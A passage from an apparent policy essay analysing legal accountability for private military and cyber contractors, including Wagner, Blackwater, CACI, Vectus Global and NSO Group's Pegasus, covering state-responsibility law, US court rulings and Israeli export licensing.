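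Wagner and Africa Corps agreed on a compromise by September 2026, after months of talks between the two governments. Wagner keeps its security and business contracts, and Africa Corps reduces its presence in the capital, according to Africa Intelligence's *Wagner and Africa Corps figure out how to work together* (2026). It is unclear who runs what remains of Wagner. Africa Intelligence refers to the forces of Dmitri Sytyi, a long-serving Wagner manager, while 24 Канал's *Спадкоємець ПВК Вагнер* (2026) names Prigozhin's son Pavel.

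Western sanctions had little to do with this outcome. The US Treasury sanctioned Wagner in 2017 and designated it a transnational criminal organisation in January 2023. The designation froze any assets it had in the United States and exposed those who helped it to sanctions, but Wagner still took Bakhmut four months later. Britain sanctioned Wagner in March 2022 and banned it as a terrorist organisation in September 2023, making membership or support a crime, but the mutiny had already broken the group's position in Russia by then. Britain added Africa Corps to its sanctions list in November 2024.

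These measures closed Western banks and markets to Wagner, but the group earned its money from the Russian budget, African governments and minerals it could sell elsewhere. Sytyi still has his contracts despite Western sanctions. Governments could do more against Wagner's helpers on their own territory. In 2025 a British court jailed Dylan Earl for 17 years for organising, on Wagner's behalf, an arson attack on a London warehouse that stored aid for Ukraine. Even in that case, prosecutors relied on the new National Security Act and did not need the terrorism ban.

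### When a state answers for a private force

The main rules are in the articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. International courts treat much of their content as binding customary law, though the articles are not a treaty. Three of the articles matter most for hired forces.

Article 4 makes a state responsible for its organs, such as its army and ministries, even when they exceed their orders. Africa Corps, which reports to the defence ministry, fairly clearly falls under it. Wagner never had official status, but the International Court of Justice accepts that an unofficial group can count as an organ if it depends on the state so completely that it has no real autonomy. Putin's remark that the state fully funded Wagner supports the view that it was such a group, but its march on Moscow is strong evidence against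 this.

Article 5 covers people and firms that a state's law empowers to exercise governmental authority, when they act in that capacity. The usual example is a private company that runs a prison. Russian law gave Wagner no such power. Wagner came closest to exercising governmental authority when it recruited convicts, since this involved deciding who could leave prison, but no published law gave it that role. A government that openly gives its contractors legal powers is therefore more exposed under Article 5 than one that keeps its contractors illegal.

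Article 8 covers a group that acts on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control, in carrying out the conduct in question. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) considered how much control is needed in its 1986 judgment in Nicaragua v. United States. Nicaragua argued that the United States was responsible for the crimes of the contras, whom it had financed, trained, armed and organised. The court disagreed, holding that the United States would have to have had "effective control" of the military or paramilitary operations in which the crimes took place. Even heavy general support, including help in choosing targets, was not enough. In 1999 an appeals chamber of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred a looser test of "overall control" for organised armed groups, but the ICJ rejected that test for state responsibility in 2007.

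To attribute Wagner's attack at Khasham to Russia, a claimant would have to show that Russian officers directed that particular attack or controlled it as it happened. Under the Nicaragua test, proof that Russia paid and armed Wagner would not be enough, and neither would a minister's permission, because permission is not an instruction. Attribution would be much easier for Bakhmut, where Wagner fought as part of Russia's offensive and with the defence ministry's ammunition. A claimant would still have to show that a given crime was an integral part of an operation that Russia controlled.

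In Africa, it may be easier to hold the state that hired Wagner responsible than to hold Russia responsible. The UN human rights office concluded that Malian troops and "foreign military personnel" killed at least 500 people in the village of Moura in March 2022. Mali is responsible for its own soldiers under Article 4, and probably for the foreigners if they took part on its instructions. Russia would be responsible for the foreigners only if it controlled that operation.

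Hiring a private force therefore gives a state a legal advantage. A state is responsible for soldiers who disobey orders, but usually not for a hired group that escapes its control. However, a state can still be responsible for supporting the group. The Nicaragua judgment held that the United States had itself intervened unlawfully by training and arming the contras. The advantage also matters less to Russia, because few courts can hear a case against it. Russia has not accepted the International Court of Justice's general jurisdiction, and it left the European human rights system in 2022.

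### Why an implausible denial can still be useful

Cormac and Aldrich think plausible deniability was largely a myth even during the Cold War. The CIA's operations in Laos, Angola and Afghanistan were open secrets. The Egyptian president Gamal Abdel Nasser knew so much about Britain's deniable war in Yemen in the 1960s that he sent its organisers a Christmas card. Leaders kept ordering such operations because the operations were useful even when they weren't secret.

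A visible operation that nobody acknowledges can show resolve while making it easier for the other side not to retaliate. Israel's strike on a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007 could deter Iran only if Iran disbelieved the Israeli denials. Ambiguity also slows alliances such as NATO, whose members must agree on what happened before they respond. It lets a government seem more powerful than it is, and leaders can look tough at home without accounting for the details. Cormac and Aldrich cite the Syrian clash of February 2018 as a case where refusing to acknowledge an operation helped defuse a crisis.

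Wagner supports them in another way. Touadéra was presumably paying partly for a connection to Moscow, so the service would have been less valuable to him if he had believed a denial of that connection.

However, the argument depends on the opponent being willing to go along with the denials, as the Americans were in 2018. Western governments sanctioned Russia over Ukraine in 2014 despite its denials. Evidence is also easier to gather now. In *Crisis of Secrecy*, de Buchet (2025) finds that better attribution has significantly strengthened NATO's collective response, although Russia still exploits the remaining ambiguity.

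Historians can also study only the operations that came to light, so those with implausible deniability are bound to seem common. Cormac and Aldrich concede that successful secrets may remain undiscovered. Their theory could also explain too much if every exposure counted as a message. They partly guard against this by requiring the target to see and understand the message. British raids in Indonesia in the 1960s failed that test because communication within the Indonesian army was poor.

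Duffield (2024), in *A narrative approach to analysis of covert action*, explains leaders' choice of covert operations by the stories about security threats that persuade the audiences on whom a government's power depends, and doubts that leaders choose mainly by calculating risks. On this view, an operation can help a leader politically without improving the country's security.

Wagner's history is the strongest reason for caution. Five years before Wagner's mutiny, Cormac and Aldrich warned that implausibly deniable operations are less precise and have more unintended consequences. As long as Russia denied its connection to the group, it could not openly impose military discipline on it. When the defence ministry finally tried, Prigozhin marched on Moscow.

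### i-Soon

i-Soon, a company based in Shanghai, is a comparable case that involves hacking instead of soldiers. It broke into foreign and domestic targets for Chinese state customers. In February 2024 someone posted hundreds of its internal files online, including staff chats, sales material and samples of stolen data. Deibert (2026), in *The Perils of Privatized Cyberwarfare*, calls i-Soon a subcontractor to China's Ministry of State Security and says the breach exposed its methods and detailed logs of its targets.

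In March 2025 US prosecutors charged eight i-Soon employees and two officers of China's Ministry of Public Security. According to the indictment, the company sometimes hacked on the instructions of that ministry or the Ministry of State Security, and sometimes on its own initiative, then tried to sell what it had stolen to their local bureaus. Under Article 8, China would be responsible for the hacks it ordered. It would be harder to hold responsible for the others, because an official who buys stolen emails afterwards did not instruct anyone to steal them.

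The Chinese government kept denying that it sponsors hacking, and the United States responded by charging individuals and seizing the company's main internet domain. Implausible deniability therefore limited escalation, as Cormac and Aldrich would expect. But most of the benefits they find in visibility are missing. A spy usually gains nothing when the target learns of the theft, and the leaked files told victims where to look for intruders. The files were also the company's own, so China's secrecy had depended on how well a small private firm looked after its data and staff.

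## Blackwater and CACI in court for abuses in Iraq

The State Department paid Blackwater to guard its diplomats in Iraq, and the Army used interrogators from CACI, a Virginia company, at Abu Ghraib prison. Nobody doubted who had hired these American contractors, so the attribution problem that protected Russia over Wagner hardly arose. Instead, prosecutors and victims struggled to find a court that could hear their cases, and then to keep those cases going. Four Blackwater guards went to prison for killings in Baghdad, but a president later pardoned them. Three former prisoners spent eighteen years suing CACI and won $42 million, but lost it on appeal.

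### The shootings in Nisour Square

On 16 September 2007 a car bomb exploded in Baghdad near an American diplomat whom Blackwater was protecting. A support team called Raven 23 set out in four armoured vehicles to help evacuate the diplomat. According to *United States v. Slatten* (2017), a ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., the team's leader ignored orders to go to an agreed checkpoint and instead took the convoy to Nisour Square, a traffic circle, and blocked it.

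Two or three minutes after the traffic stopped, a bullet hit the driver of a white Kia in the forehead. Two Iraqi police officers ran to the car and signalled to the convoy to stop shooting. The Kia rolled forward with its driver dead. The guards fired heavily into it and set it on fire with grenades, killing the woman in the passenger seat, who had been screaming for her son. They then shot at people who were hiding or running away.

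The guards killed or wounded at least 31 civilians. An Iraqi inquiry counted 17 dead, and FBI investigators concluded that at least 14 of the killings were unjustified. The guards said they had come under fire. Two witnesses thought they had heard a Kalashnikov, but nobody testified to seeing an insurgent's weapon in the square.

### Which court could try the guards

Iraq could not prosecute the Blackwater guards because of Order 17, which the American-led occupation authority had issued in its final form on 27 June 2004, the day before it handed power to an Iraqi government. The order made foreign contractors immune from Iraqi legal process for acts they performed under their contracts. Only the state that had sent them could waive the immunity, and Iraqi courts had to accept that state's certification that they had acted under their contracts. The United States did not waive the immunity,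 and the order stayed in force until the beginning of 2009. Iraq announced that it was withdrawing Blackwater's licence, but the company's guards were escorting diplomats again within days.

The American military could not try them either. It had once court-martialled civilians who accompanied its forces abroad, but the Supreme Court ended the practice in 1957 and 1960. Most American criminal law does not apply overseas, so there were then many crimes by these civilians that no court was willing to try. In 2000 Congress passed the Military Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Act (MEJA), which lets federal courts try serious crimes committed abroad by civilians working for the Defense Department or its contractors.

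This first version did not cover the civilian contractors at Abu Ghraib who worked under an Interior Department contract, and it would not have covered Blackwater, which worked for the State Department. After photographs of the abuse at Abu Ghraib became public in 2004, Congress extended the Act to other agencies' contractors, but only "to the extent" that their work supported the Pentagon's mission abroad. Prosecutors later used the extended Act in the Nisour Square case.

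The guards argued that the law still did not cover them. Protecting diplomats is the State Department's job by statute, and they said that securing a traffic circle for an evacuation was not part of the military's mission. Prosecutors replied with testimony from officers and a former deputy defence secretary that by 2007 the military's mission in Iraq included rebuilding the country, which the diplomats were helping to do. Blackwater had also taken over escort duty from Army platoons, which could then return to their own work.

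The appeals court accepted this, holding that the guards' employment at the time had to relate to the military mission but the shooting itself did not have to. It declined to say whether a State Department cook who assaulted someone in Iraq would be covered, and one of the three judges dissented in part. The guards' *Slough v. United States Petition for Certiorari* (2018) called the court's interpretation "virtually boundless". The Supreme Court refused to hear the case on 14 May 2018 (SCOTUSblog, *Slough v. United States*, 2018).

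A narrower reading of one clause would have acquitted all four men on every count, and there was nowhere else to try them because Order 17 barred Iraqi courts from doing so. The guards' narrower reading had some support in the text, because "to the extent" suggests a limit. Senators repeatedly proposed a law covering every federal contractor abroad, which would have removed the doubt, but it never passed.

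### Compelled statements and a missed deadline

The State Department nearly prevented the prosecution by requiring the team to give statements immediately after the shootings, as it routinely did after guards fired their weapons. The Constitution protects people from having to incriminate themselves, so prosecutors may not use compelled statements, or evidence derived from them, against the people who made them.

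Prosecutors indicted five guards in December 2008. A sixth, Jeremy Ridgeway, pleaded guilty and agreed to testify. A year later the trial judge dismissed the case because grand jury witnesses had relied on the guards' compelled statements. In 2011 the appeals court agreed that the government could not use the statements, but told the judge to examine their effect guard by guard. If it had upheld the dismissal, the case would very probably have ended, since every witness who had read the statements would have remained suspect. The government brought in new prosecutors and a new grand jury, dropped the charges against one guard and indicted the other four again.

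The government then let the time limit for manslaughter run out on Nicholas Slatten, the sniper it accused of killing the Kia's driver. Prosecutors had dropped him from the first case, so the 2011 ruling had not revived the charges against him. The appeals court threw out his charges in April 2014 and called the government's delay an "inexplicable failure". Murder has no time limit, so prosecutors charged him with first-degree murder, offering to reduce the charge if he waived the manslaughter deadline. Slatten called the new charge revenge for his successful appeal, but the courts disagreed.

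After a trial in the summer of 2014, a jury convicted Slatten of murder and Paul Slough, Evan Liberty and Dustin Heard of manslaughter and other crimes. Much of the evidence came from their teammates. Ridgeway testified that Slatten had boasted about shooting someone, and others said he had a habit of firing first to provoke a response. Slatten received a life sentence, and the other three each received 30 years and a day.

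In August 2017 the appeals court upheld most of the convictions but found the mandatory 30-year sentences unconstitutionally harsh. It also ordered a new trial for Slatten. One of his co-defendants had said soon after the attack that he had fired the first shots himself, and the court held that Slatten should have had a separate trial at which the jury could hear this. The retrial ended in September 2018 with a divided jury, but the government tried him a third time and won a murder conviction in December. Slatten again received a life sentence. The other three received new sentences of between about 12 and 15 years.

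On 22 December 2020 President Trump pardoned all four convicted Blackwater guards, a decision no later president could revoke. The White House cited public support for the men and a disclosure by prosecutors that the lead Iraqi investigator might have had ties to insurgents. Neither reason discredits the testimony from members of the guards' own team, Raven 23. UN experts on mercenaries protested that the pardons breached America's duty to hold war criminals to account.

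The US government employed the guards through Blackwater, took the statements that almost ruined the case, prosecuted the men and then released them. It never charged Blackwater with the killings. The company, which had renamed itself Xe Services, settled the first civil suits by victims in January 2010. That August it agreed to pay the State Department $42 million over hundreds of breaches of export rules. The export breaches therefore cost the company more visibly than the deaths did, because such breaches are easier to prove, using a company's files and without witnesses from Baghdad.

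### Al Shimari v. CACI

In 2008, school principal Suhail Al Shimari, fruit seller Asa'ad Al-Zuba'e and journalist Salah Al-Ejaili sued CACI, but not its employees, over abuse at Abu Ghraib. They testified to beatings, sexual abuse and forced nudity at the prison in 2003 and 2004. Courts-martial convicted eleven soldiers over the abuse, but prosecutors never charged anyone from CACI. A 2004 Army inquiry had named a CACI interrogator among four people it suspected of direct or indirect responsibility.

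Fortune (2024) reported that the men accused CACI's interrogators of conspiring with military police to "soften up" detainees before questioning, but did not claim that CACI's staff had beaten them. CACI said it was being unfairly associated with the reckless acts of the military police. The first jury deadlocked in spring 2024. In November, a second jury found the company liable for conspiracy to commit torture and cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment, and awarded each man $3 million in compensatory damages and $11 million in punitive damages.

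The case began with 20 claims, but only two were left by the trial, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fourth Circuit Affirms $42 Million Jury Verdict in Abu Ghraib Case*. The Center for Constitutional Rights' *Following Radical Supreme Court Ruling, Appeals Court Strikes Down Historic Verdict* (2026), a statement from the group that represented the plaintiffs, reports more than twenty motions to dismiss. CACI had four main defences, any one of which would have spared it from liability.

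#### Political question

American courts will not decide questions that the Constitution leaves to Congress or the president, such as whether a war is wise. CACI argued that judging its interrogators meant judging how the Army ran a prison in wartime. The trial judge agreed and dismissed the case in 2015. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, reinstated it in 2016. The appeals court held that courts may always review acts that were unlawful when the contractor committed them, even if the military controlled the contractor. The military's control matters only where the lawfulness of the conduct is in doubt.

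The distinction works well for torture, which is illegal whatever a commander thinks, but less well for a negligent repair or a badly guarded gate, where the court may have to ask whether the military's own choices were reasonable.

#### Derivative immunity

The US government cannot be sued without its consent, and CACI claimed to share that immunity because it worked for the government. CACI relied on *Yearsley* (1940), in which a contractor building dikes for the government on the Missouri River had washed away part of a landowner's property. The Supreme Court held that the contractor was not liable for carrying out work that the government had validly authorised.

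The Supreme Court settled the meaning of that ruling in February 2026, in *GEO Group, Inc. v. Menocal*. GEO Group runs an immigration detention centre in Colorado. It made detainees clean the common areas unpaid, with up to 72 hours of solitary confinement for those who refused, and paid them $1 a day for other work. The company said the government had authorised this. The trial judge found that the contract contained no such instruction, and GEO tried to appeal before trial.

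All nine justices agreed that the contractor had to wait until after trial to appeal, and eight joined at least part of Justice Kagan's opinion. Immunity protects a defendant even if he broke the law, so it would be worthless after a trial. *Yearsley* protects a contractor only if the contractor stayed within a lawful instruction, so it is an ordinary defence that an appeal court can consider at the end of the case.

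The ruling mostly prevents contractors from delaying trial with an early appeal. CACI appealed on this point in 2019, shortly before its trial date. The Fourth Circuit dismissed the appeal, but the trial had stopped, and the Supreme Court did not reject the company's petition until 2021. The defence itself survives, and a company that can produce a valid order may still win. According to a commentary on the legal directory Chambers, the Fourth Circuit's March 2026 decision in CACI's case requires proof of a specific government authorisation.

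#### Claims arising from combat

Contractors rely on *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) to argue that federal law displaces, or pre-empts, state-law claims against them. A Marine pilot had drowned after a helicopter crash, and his father said the escape hatch should have opened inward, but the government's contract required it to open outward. The Supreme Court held that a manufacturer was not liable under state law for a design if the government had approved precise specifications, the equipment matched them and the manufacturer had warned of any dangers it knew about.

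Lower courts extended this rule from cases about helicopters to cases about interrogation. In *Saleh v. Titan*, an earlier group of Iraqis sued CACI and Titan, which had supplied interpreters to Abu Ghraib. Silberman (2009), writing for two of the three appeals judges in Washington, held that state law could not apply to a contractor working within combat activities over which the military kept command. The third judge, Merrick Garland, objected that nobody had ordered the contractors to abuse prisoners, and that they could have obeyed state law without breaching their contracts.

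Seventeen years later, in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (April 2026), the Supreme Court sided with Garland. A Taliban operative working for a subcontractor at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan had built a suicide vest using borrowed tools that he did not need for his job. The explosion killed five people and left a soldier, Winston Hencely, permanently disabled. The Army blamed the contractor, Fluor, for failing to supervise the man. The Court held by six votes to three that Hencely could sue under South Carolina law, because the military had neither ordered nor authorised the failure. Under the ruling, a contractor that breaches the government's instructions cannot use the government's interest in running a war as a defence.

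Justice Alito's dissent raised the serious objection that commanders may face cross-examination about their policy of hiring Afghans, which they had adopted for strategic reasons. Fluor had said it would blame the military, which had cleared the bomber to work at Bagram despite knowing of his Taliban past. The majority answered that Congress can protect contractors if it wants to, as it did for those who tested atomic weapons. The soldier also had no alternative, since he could not sue the government.

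*Hencely* would have removed the obstacle that defeated the *Saleh* case for an Iraqi plaintiff, but it came too late for Al Shimari and the others. In 2013 their trial judge had dismissed their remaining state-law claims on a different ground, holding that Iraqi law governed the claims and, as the occupation authority had left it, did not permit liability. The occupation's rules therefore protected contractors in an American civil court as well as in Iraqi criminal courts.

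#### The Alien Tort Statute

After that, the plaintiffs had only the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in federal court over violations of international law but does not list which violations qualify. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Supreme Court allowed judges to recognise a few modern ones if the rules against them were clearly defined and widely accepted by nations. The Court later barred suits over conduct abroad without a strong enough connection to the United States. CACI used each new limit to seek dismissal, but the suit survived each time, partly because the United States, not Iraq, controlled Abu Ghraib.

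The Fourth Circuit upheld the verdict by two votes to one on 12 March 2026. On 23 June the Supreme Court decided *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), in which followers of a religious movement said that Cisco had built surveillance technology that helped China find and persecute them. The Court held by six votes to three that judges may not create new claims under the statute, reasoning that this is a job for Congress and that such cases nearly always affect foreign policy. Only the offences that lawyers recognised in the eighteenth century may remain: piracy, attacks on ambassadors and breaches of safe conduct.

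CACI asked the Fourth Circuit to reconsider. The plaintiffs replied that their treatment resembled piracy, since the company had acted cruelly, for profit, without a state's authority and outside the control of any foreign government. The court had called CACI "modern-day pirates" in March. According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026), it rejected the comparison in a brief opinion on 28 August and ordered the case dismissed.

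The dismissal was "without prejudice", so it does not itself bar another suit. But the abuse happened more than twenty years ago, and time limits for injury claims are usually a few years. *Cisco* also cited the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991 as the remedy Congress had provided. That law covers only individuals who act under the authority of a foreign state, so it could not have applied to an American company at an American-run prison.

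Together, the 2026 rulings favour people, such as Hencely, whom a contractor injures by disobeying its client, but are much worse for foreigners injured with the client's approval. Those foreigners must now sue soon after the event, under state or foreign law, and show that the government did not validly authorise the conduct. An AI developer sued over military use of its model would likewise have reason to argue about what the government had authorised. Plaintiffs in the Cisco case are trying to keep state-law claims in federal court under the old statute, and the outcome will show how far that route remains open.

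The only Abu Ghraib plaintiffs to win a jury verdict have so far received no money, but in 2012 Engility Holdings paid $5.28 million to settle a separate suit by 71 former detainees, including Abu Ghraib prisoners. Engility had taken over the former Titan business when L-3 Communications spun it off that year.

### The Montreux Document and the Code of Conduct

Courts act only after someone is hurt, if at all, but governments and companies have also written rules to govern contractors' behaviour before harm occurs. One example is the Montreux Document, which seventeen states, including the United States, Britain, China and Iraq, endorsed on 17 September 2008, a year and a day after the shootings. Nearly 60 states now support it, but Russia, Israel and Haiti do not.

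The Montreux Document lists 27 existing legal duties and more than 70 recommended practices. A state that hires contractors keeps its own obligations under the laws of war, and may not hand over tasks that those laws reserve for its officers, such as commanding a prisoner-of-war camp. The recommendations include vetting companies, training their staff and making sure that some court can try them. The United States endorsed the document before it indicted the Blackwater guards. Nobody can enforce the document itself, because it is not a treaty and has no court. Its main use is to stop a government from claiming that no law covers contractors.

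Private security companies made their own promises in the International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers, which 58 firms, including Xe Services (formerly Blackwater), signed in Geneva in November 2010. The code allows guards to use lethal force only in self-defence or to protect others from an imminent threat of death or serious injury, or to prevent a grave crime that threatens life. It also bans torture and requires companies to report incidents and vet their staff. Signing was free, and about 700 firms had signed by 2013.

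In September 2013 an association took over supervision of the code. Companies, civil society groups and governments share control of its board, and the founding governments included the United States, Britain and Switzerland. Fewer than 150 of the 700 signatories joined at the start, which suggests that many had signed for the publicity. Members must obtain certification, report on their work and accept monitoring, and the association hears complaints.

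The International Code of Conduct Association can suspend or expel a member, but it cannot fine anyone, compel testimony or award compensation, and a company that dislikes its findings can leave. Most of its published penalties have been for missed certifications, reports or fees, not for violence. Its influence comes from customers. The State Department requires firms that bid for its worldwide security contracts to be members, and Swiss law requires Swiss-based security companies that work abroad to follow the code. Avant describes how customers influence firms through what they buy, but this stops working when the customer does not care how a firm behaves.

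### American contractors in Gaza

In May 2025 the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, a private organisation with American and Israeli backing, began distributing food in Gaza. Safe Reach Solutions ran the sites, and UG Solutions, a North Carolina firm, supplied armed guards, many of them American veterans. Israeli troops held the surrounding area. By the end of July the UN human rights office had counted 859 people killed near the sites, and attributed most of the deaths to the Israeli military. Two contractors told the Associated Press that colleagues had fired live ammunition and stun grenades as hungry people gathered. The companies denied firing at civilians. The foundation closed its operation in November.

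MEJA would probably not reach these guards. They worked for a private foundation that the State Department had promised $30 million, and a grant is a weaker link to the government than a federal contract. Prosecutors would also have to connect the guards' work to the Pentagon's mission, as they did in Blackwater's case. The War Crimes Act fits better because it covers Americans who deliberately kill civilians in a war anywhere. But prosecutors would have to prove intent, and the Justice Department has almost never used the law.

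Civil plaintiffs would have better prospects than in 2009. No American commander gave the guards orders, so the contractor defences would have little basis, and a victim could sue UG Solutions in the United States. It would be difficult, however, to show that a particular bullet came from a guard and not from a nearby soldier. Neither company belonged to the code's association when the sites opened. The Montreux Document assumes that a state hires the contractor, but here a foundation did. The United States still had duties as the home state, but Israel, which controlled access to the sites, had never endorsed the document.

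### Vectus Global in Haiti

Erik Prince, who founded Blackwater, now runs Vectus Global, which Haiti's government hired in 2025 to help fight the gangs that control most of the capital. That August he told Reuters that he had a ten-year agreement, that his staff would help collect taxes at the border with the Dominican Republic, and that he expected to retake the main roads within about a year. He planned to send nearly 200 people, including snipers, with helicopters and boats. A government task force that Vectus supported was already attacking gangs with explosive drones. In September a drone strike in the Cité Soleil district killed eight children, according to residents and local human rights workers. Nobody has publicly established who was flying the drone.

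MEJA cannot apply, since the client is Haiti. The War Crimes Act might apply, but only if the fighting counts as an armed conflict, and lawyers dispute whether gang violence does. Haitian courts have the clearest claim to jurisdiction, but they barely function in the capital, and the government that would have to prosecute Vectus is also its client. If a victim sued in the United States, Vectus could try to claim Haiti's immunity, as NSO Group tried to claim its clients' immunity when WhatsApp sued it. In 2025, Vectus was not a member of the code's association, and Haiti had no policy of requiring membership.

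The export rules still require Prince and his American employees to get the State Department's approval to provide military training or assistance abroad, wherever the company is registered. Washington can refuse, attach conditions or withdraw permission, which gives it more power over Vectus than any court has had so far. But to use that power, licensing officials would have to know how the drones were being used, and when Avant studied the system, she found that companies had no duty to report it.

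## NSO Group and Israel's export licences

Israel requires its defence exporters to report back after a sale. Its best-known licensee, NSO Group, sells Pegasus, spyware that soon becomes of little use to a client if NSO stops maintaining it. Israel should therefore have had much more control over NSO than the United States had over MPRI, but NSO's clients still hacked opposition politicians, lawyers and a ruler's former wife.

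### How Pegasus works

A client usually starts with the target's phone number. It can send a link and hope that the target taps it, or it can use a zero-click attack, which exploits a flaw in how the phone handles incoming data, such as a message. A zero-click attack requires no action from the target, who may never notice it. Once the phone's maker fixes the flaw, the attack stops working and NSO has to find or buy another zero-day.

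Experts from Poland's Internal Security Agency (ABW) examined the Pegasus system Poland had bought, and prosecutors published the main findings in October 2026. According to TVN24's *Brak pełnej kontroli i dane wysyłane poza Polskę*, Pegasus could collect messages, emails, calls, photos, browsing history and location data. It could also switch on the camera and microphone, and read messages from before the surveillance began if they were still on the phone. The software gathered the data on the phone, encrypted it and sent it to a server. Encrypted messaging apps offer little protection because they protect messages in transit, while Pegasus reads them on the phone.

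### How Israel approves a sale

Israel controls defence exports under the *Defense Export Control Law, 5766-2007* (Israeli Ministry of Defense, 2007, in English). The law covers dual-use items on the Wassenaar lists if they are meant for defence forces, which include police and intelligence services. Spyware for a police force can therefore need a defence licence.

An exporter such as NSO must first register with the ministry. It then needs a marketing licence before it promotes a sale, and even an unpaid conversation about a possible deal legally counts as marketing. The export itself needs a separate licence, which the ministry can refuse even if it has allowed the marketing. The ministry can demand a declaration from the client about how it will use the product, and a certificate from the client's government confirming the user and the intended use.

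A committee from the defence ministry, the foreign ministry and the security services advises on marketing licences. If the two ministries disagree and their senior officials cannot settle the matter, a committee of ministers decides. For export licences, the defence ministry only has to consult the foreign ministry.

The law's stated purposes are national security, foreign relations, international obligations and "other vital interests of the State". Officials may refuse a licence because of the exporter's record, the product, its user or its purpose, or because the client broke earlier promises. The list of reasons does not mention human rights, but it is open-ended, so officials could consider them. *Message from Director*, by the head of the Defense Export Control Agency, which handles licensing, describes the agency's work as balancing security needs with "political considerations",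 international commitments and the needs of the defence industry.

After a sale, the exporter must report every year on who the user is and what the product is for, and keep records for ten years. Officials can inspect its premises. Exporting without a licence, or in breach of one, can bring three years in prison, or five if the exporter breaks a restriction on particular countries. These rules are much stricter than the American ones that Avant described, but they bind the exporter and not the client. Officials cannot search the offices of a foreign police force that buys from NSO, and an exporter can truthfully report that the end use is "fighting crime" without knowing any target's name.

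Orbach (2021) reported in *Israel defense ministry slashes cyber export list, drops Saudi Arabia, UAE* that in early November 2021 Israel's defence ministry cut the number of countries to which Israeli firms could sell cyber tools from 102 to 37. The new list was mostly European states, with the United States, Canada and a few others. It no longer included Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Morocco or Mexico, and Hungary and Poland were also absent. The ministry did not confirm the cut and told Orbach that Israel does not disclose its export policy. The figures rest on one newspaper's reporting, which other outlets repeated.

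NSO had always said that it sold only to countries the ministry had approved. Orbach concluded from the old list that, if this was true, the ministry had approved the sales that were now causing the scandal. The United States had put NSO on the Entity List that same month, and Orbach could not establish whether the ministry had cut its own list because it knew the US listing was coming.

In December 2021 the ministry also tightened the declaration that clients sign. According to DW's *Israel monitoring cyber exports closer* (2021), a client state now has to promise to use the tools only against terrorism and serious crime, and the ministry warned that it could revoke the licence and have the system shut down if the client broke that promise. The ministry could already revoke licences, so the change mainly made the client's promise more explicit, and enforcement still depends on someone discovering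 a violation.

### Spyware as diplomacy

Foreign policy clearly affects these decisions, since the law lists it as a purpose and gives diplomats a seat on the committee. It is harder to establish whether Israel has traded licences for particular favours, because most of the evidence comes from anonymous officials.

The fullest account is by Ronen Bergman and Mark Mazzetti, who wrote in The New York Times in January 2022 that Israel had used Pegasus to win friends in the Gulf and elsewhere. They reported that Saudi Arabia bought the system in 2017, and that NSO cut it off after Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018 but restored it the next year. By their account, when the export licence expired in 2020, the defence ministry declined to renew it, citing Saudi abuses. Without a licence, NSO could no longer maintain the system, and it began to fail. The crown prince then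 called Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, whose office ordered the ministry to fix the problem. At the time, Israel was negotiating for its airliners to cross Saudi airspace on their way to the Gulf. Netanyahu denied offering spyware to foreign leaders in return for diplomatic gains.

If the account is right, the licensing system worked as it should until a politician overruled the ministry's refusal. No published document confirms the telephone call. For the Emirates, there is a court record. In 2021 the High Court in London found that agents of Dubai's ruler, or of the Emirati state, had used Pegasus to hack his former wife, Princess Haya, and her lawyers during a custody case. The judgment shows that the Emirates had NSO's software, but not why Israel allowed the sale.

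Bergman and Mazzetti also connected sales to Hungary and India with Netanyahu's efforts to befriend their leaders. In November 2021 a senior member of Hungary's governing party admitted that the interior ministry had bought Pegasus, so only the motive for the sale is in doubt. India has neither confirmed nor denied a purchase. The Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists, found import records showing that India's domestic intelligence service received equipment from NSO in April 2017. Three months later Narendra Modi became the first Indian prime minister to visit Israel, and in 2019 India voted with Israel at the United Nations against a Palestinian organisation. But India was also buying large quantities of Israeli weapons, and it is impossible to tell from a single vote which purchase, if any, influenced it.

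In March 2022 the same two reporters wrote that Ukraine had sought Pegasus for years, but Israel blocked the sale for fear of angering Russia, whose forces in Syria could obstruct Israeli air strikes there. Estonia had already made a down payment when a Russian official raised the matter with Israel. The ministry then barred Estonia from using the software against Russian phone numbers. Israel did not refuse Estonia altogether, and Estonia was on the list of 37 countries that Orbach had published a few months earlier.

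The Polish inquiry later gave the Estonian story some support. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Komisja śledcza wskazała, kto ponosi polityczną odpowiedzialność za Pegasusa*, a newspaper report on a parliamentary debate, the inquiry's chair, Magdalena Sroka, said that Poland could not use Pegasus against Russia, Israel, Iran, North Korea, Ukraine or the United States. Prime Minister Donald Tusk gave a shorter list of Russia, Belarus and North Korea, and said it came from the contract. Neither politician explained who had insisted on the exclusions. Both lists include Russia, the most obvious target for a Polish counter-intelligence tool.

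In July 2024 The Guardian and Forbidden Stories, a group of investigative journalists, reported on files that hackers had taken from Israel's justice ministry. The files indicated that in July 2020 Israeli officials had seized documents from NSO under a secret court order, to stop the company from handing them over to WhatsApp, which was suing it in the United States. The government feared serious damage to Israel's diplomacy and security. Leaked files are better evidence than an unnamed official's memory, though nobody outside the government can check whether they are complete. A state that regards a company's customer records as a diplomatic secret has good reason to protect the company in a foreign court, even if it disapproves of the company's conduct.

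### Poland's use of Pegasus

Poland's use of Pegasus has come under closer official scrutiny than any other client state's, mainly because its government changed. Its Central Anti-Corruption Bureau bought the system in 2017, when the national-conservative Law and Justice party (PiS) was in power. RMF24's *PiS chce odtajnienia stenogramu z posiedzenia ws. Pegasusa* gives the price as 33.4 million zloty (about $9 million at the time), of which 25 million came from the Justice Fund, which is meant for crime victims. Tusk has put the total above 60 million, and nobody has explained the difference.

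Some officials had doubts from the beginning. According to Sroka, some of the services thought the software was unsafe and did not want it, and in 2017 the police concluded that Polish law gave them no basis for using it. Bogdan Święczkowski, then the national prosecutor, gave the opposite legal opinion that July. The anti-corruption bureau never obtained the security accreditation the system required.

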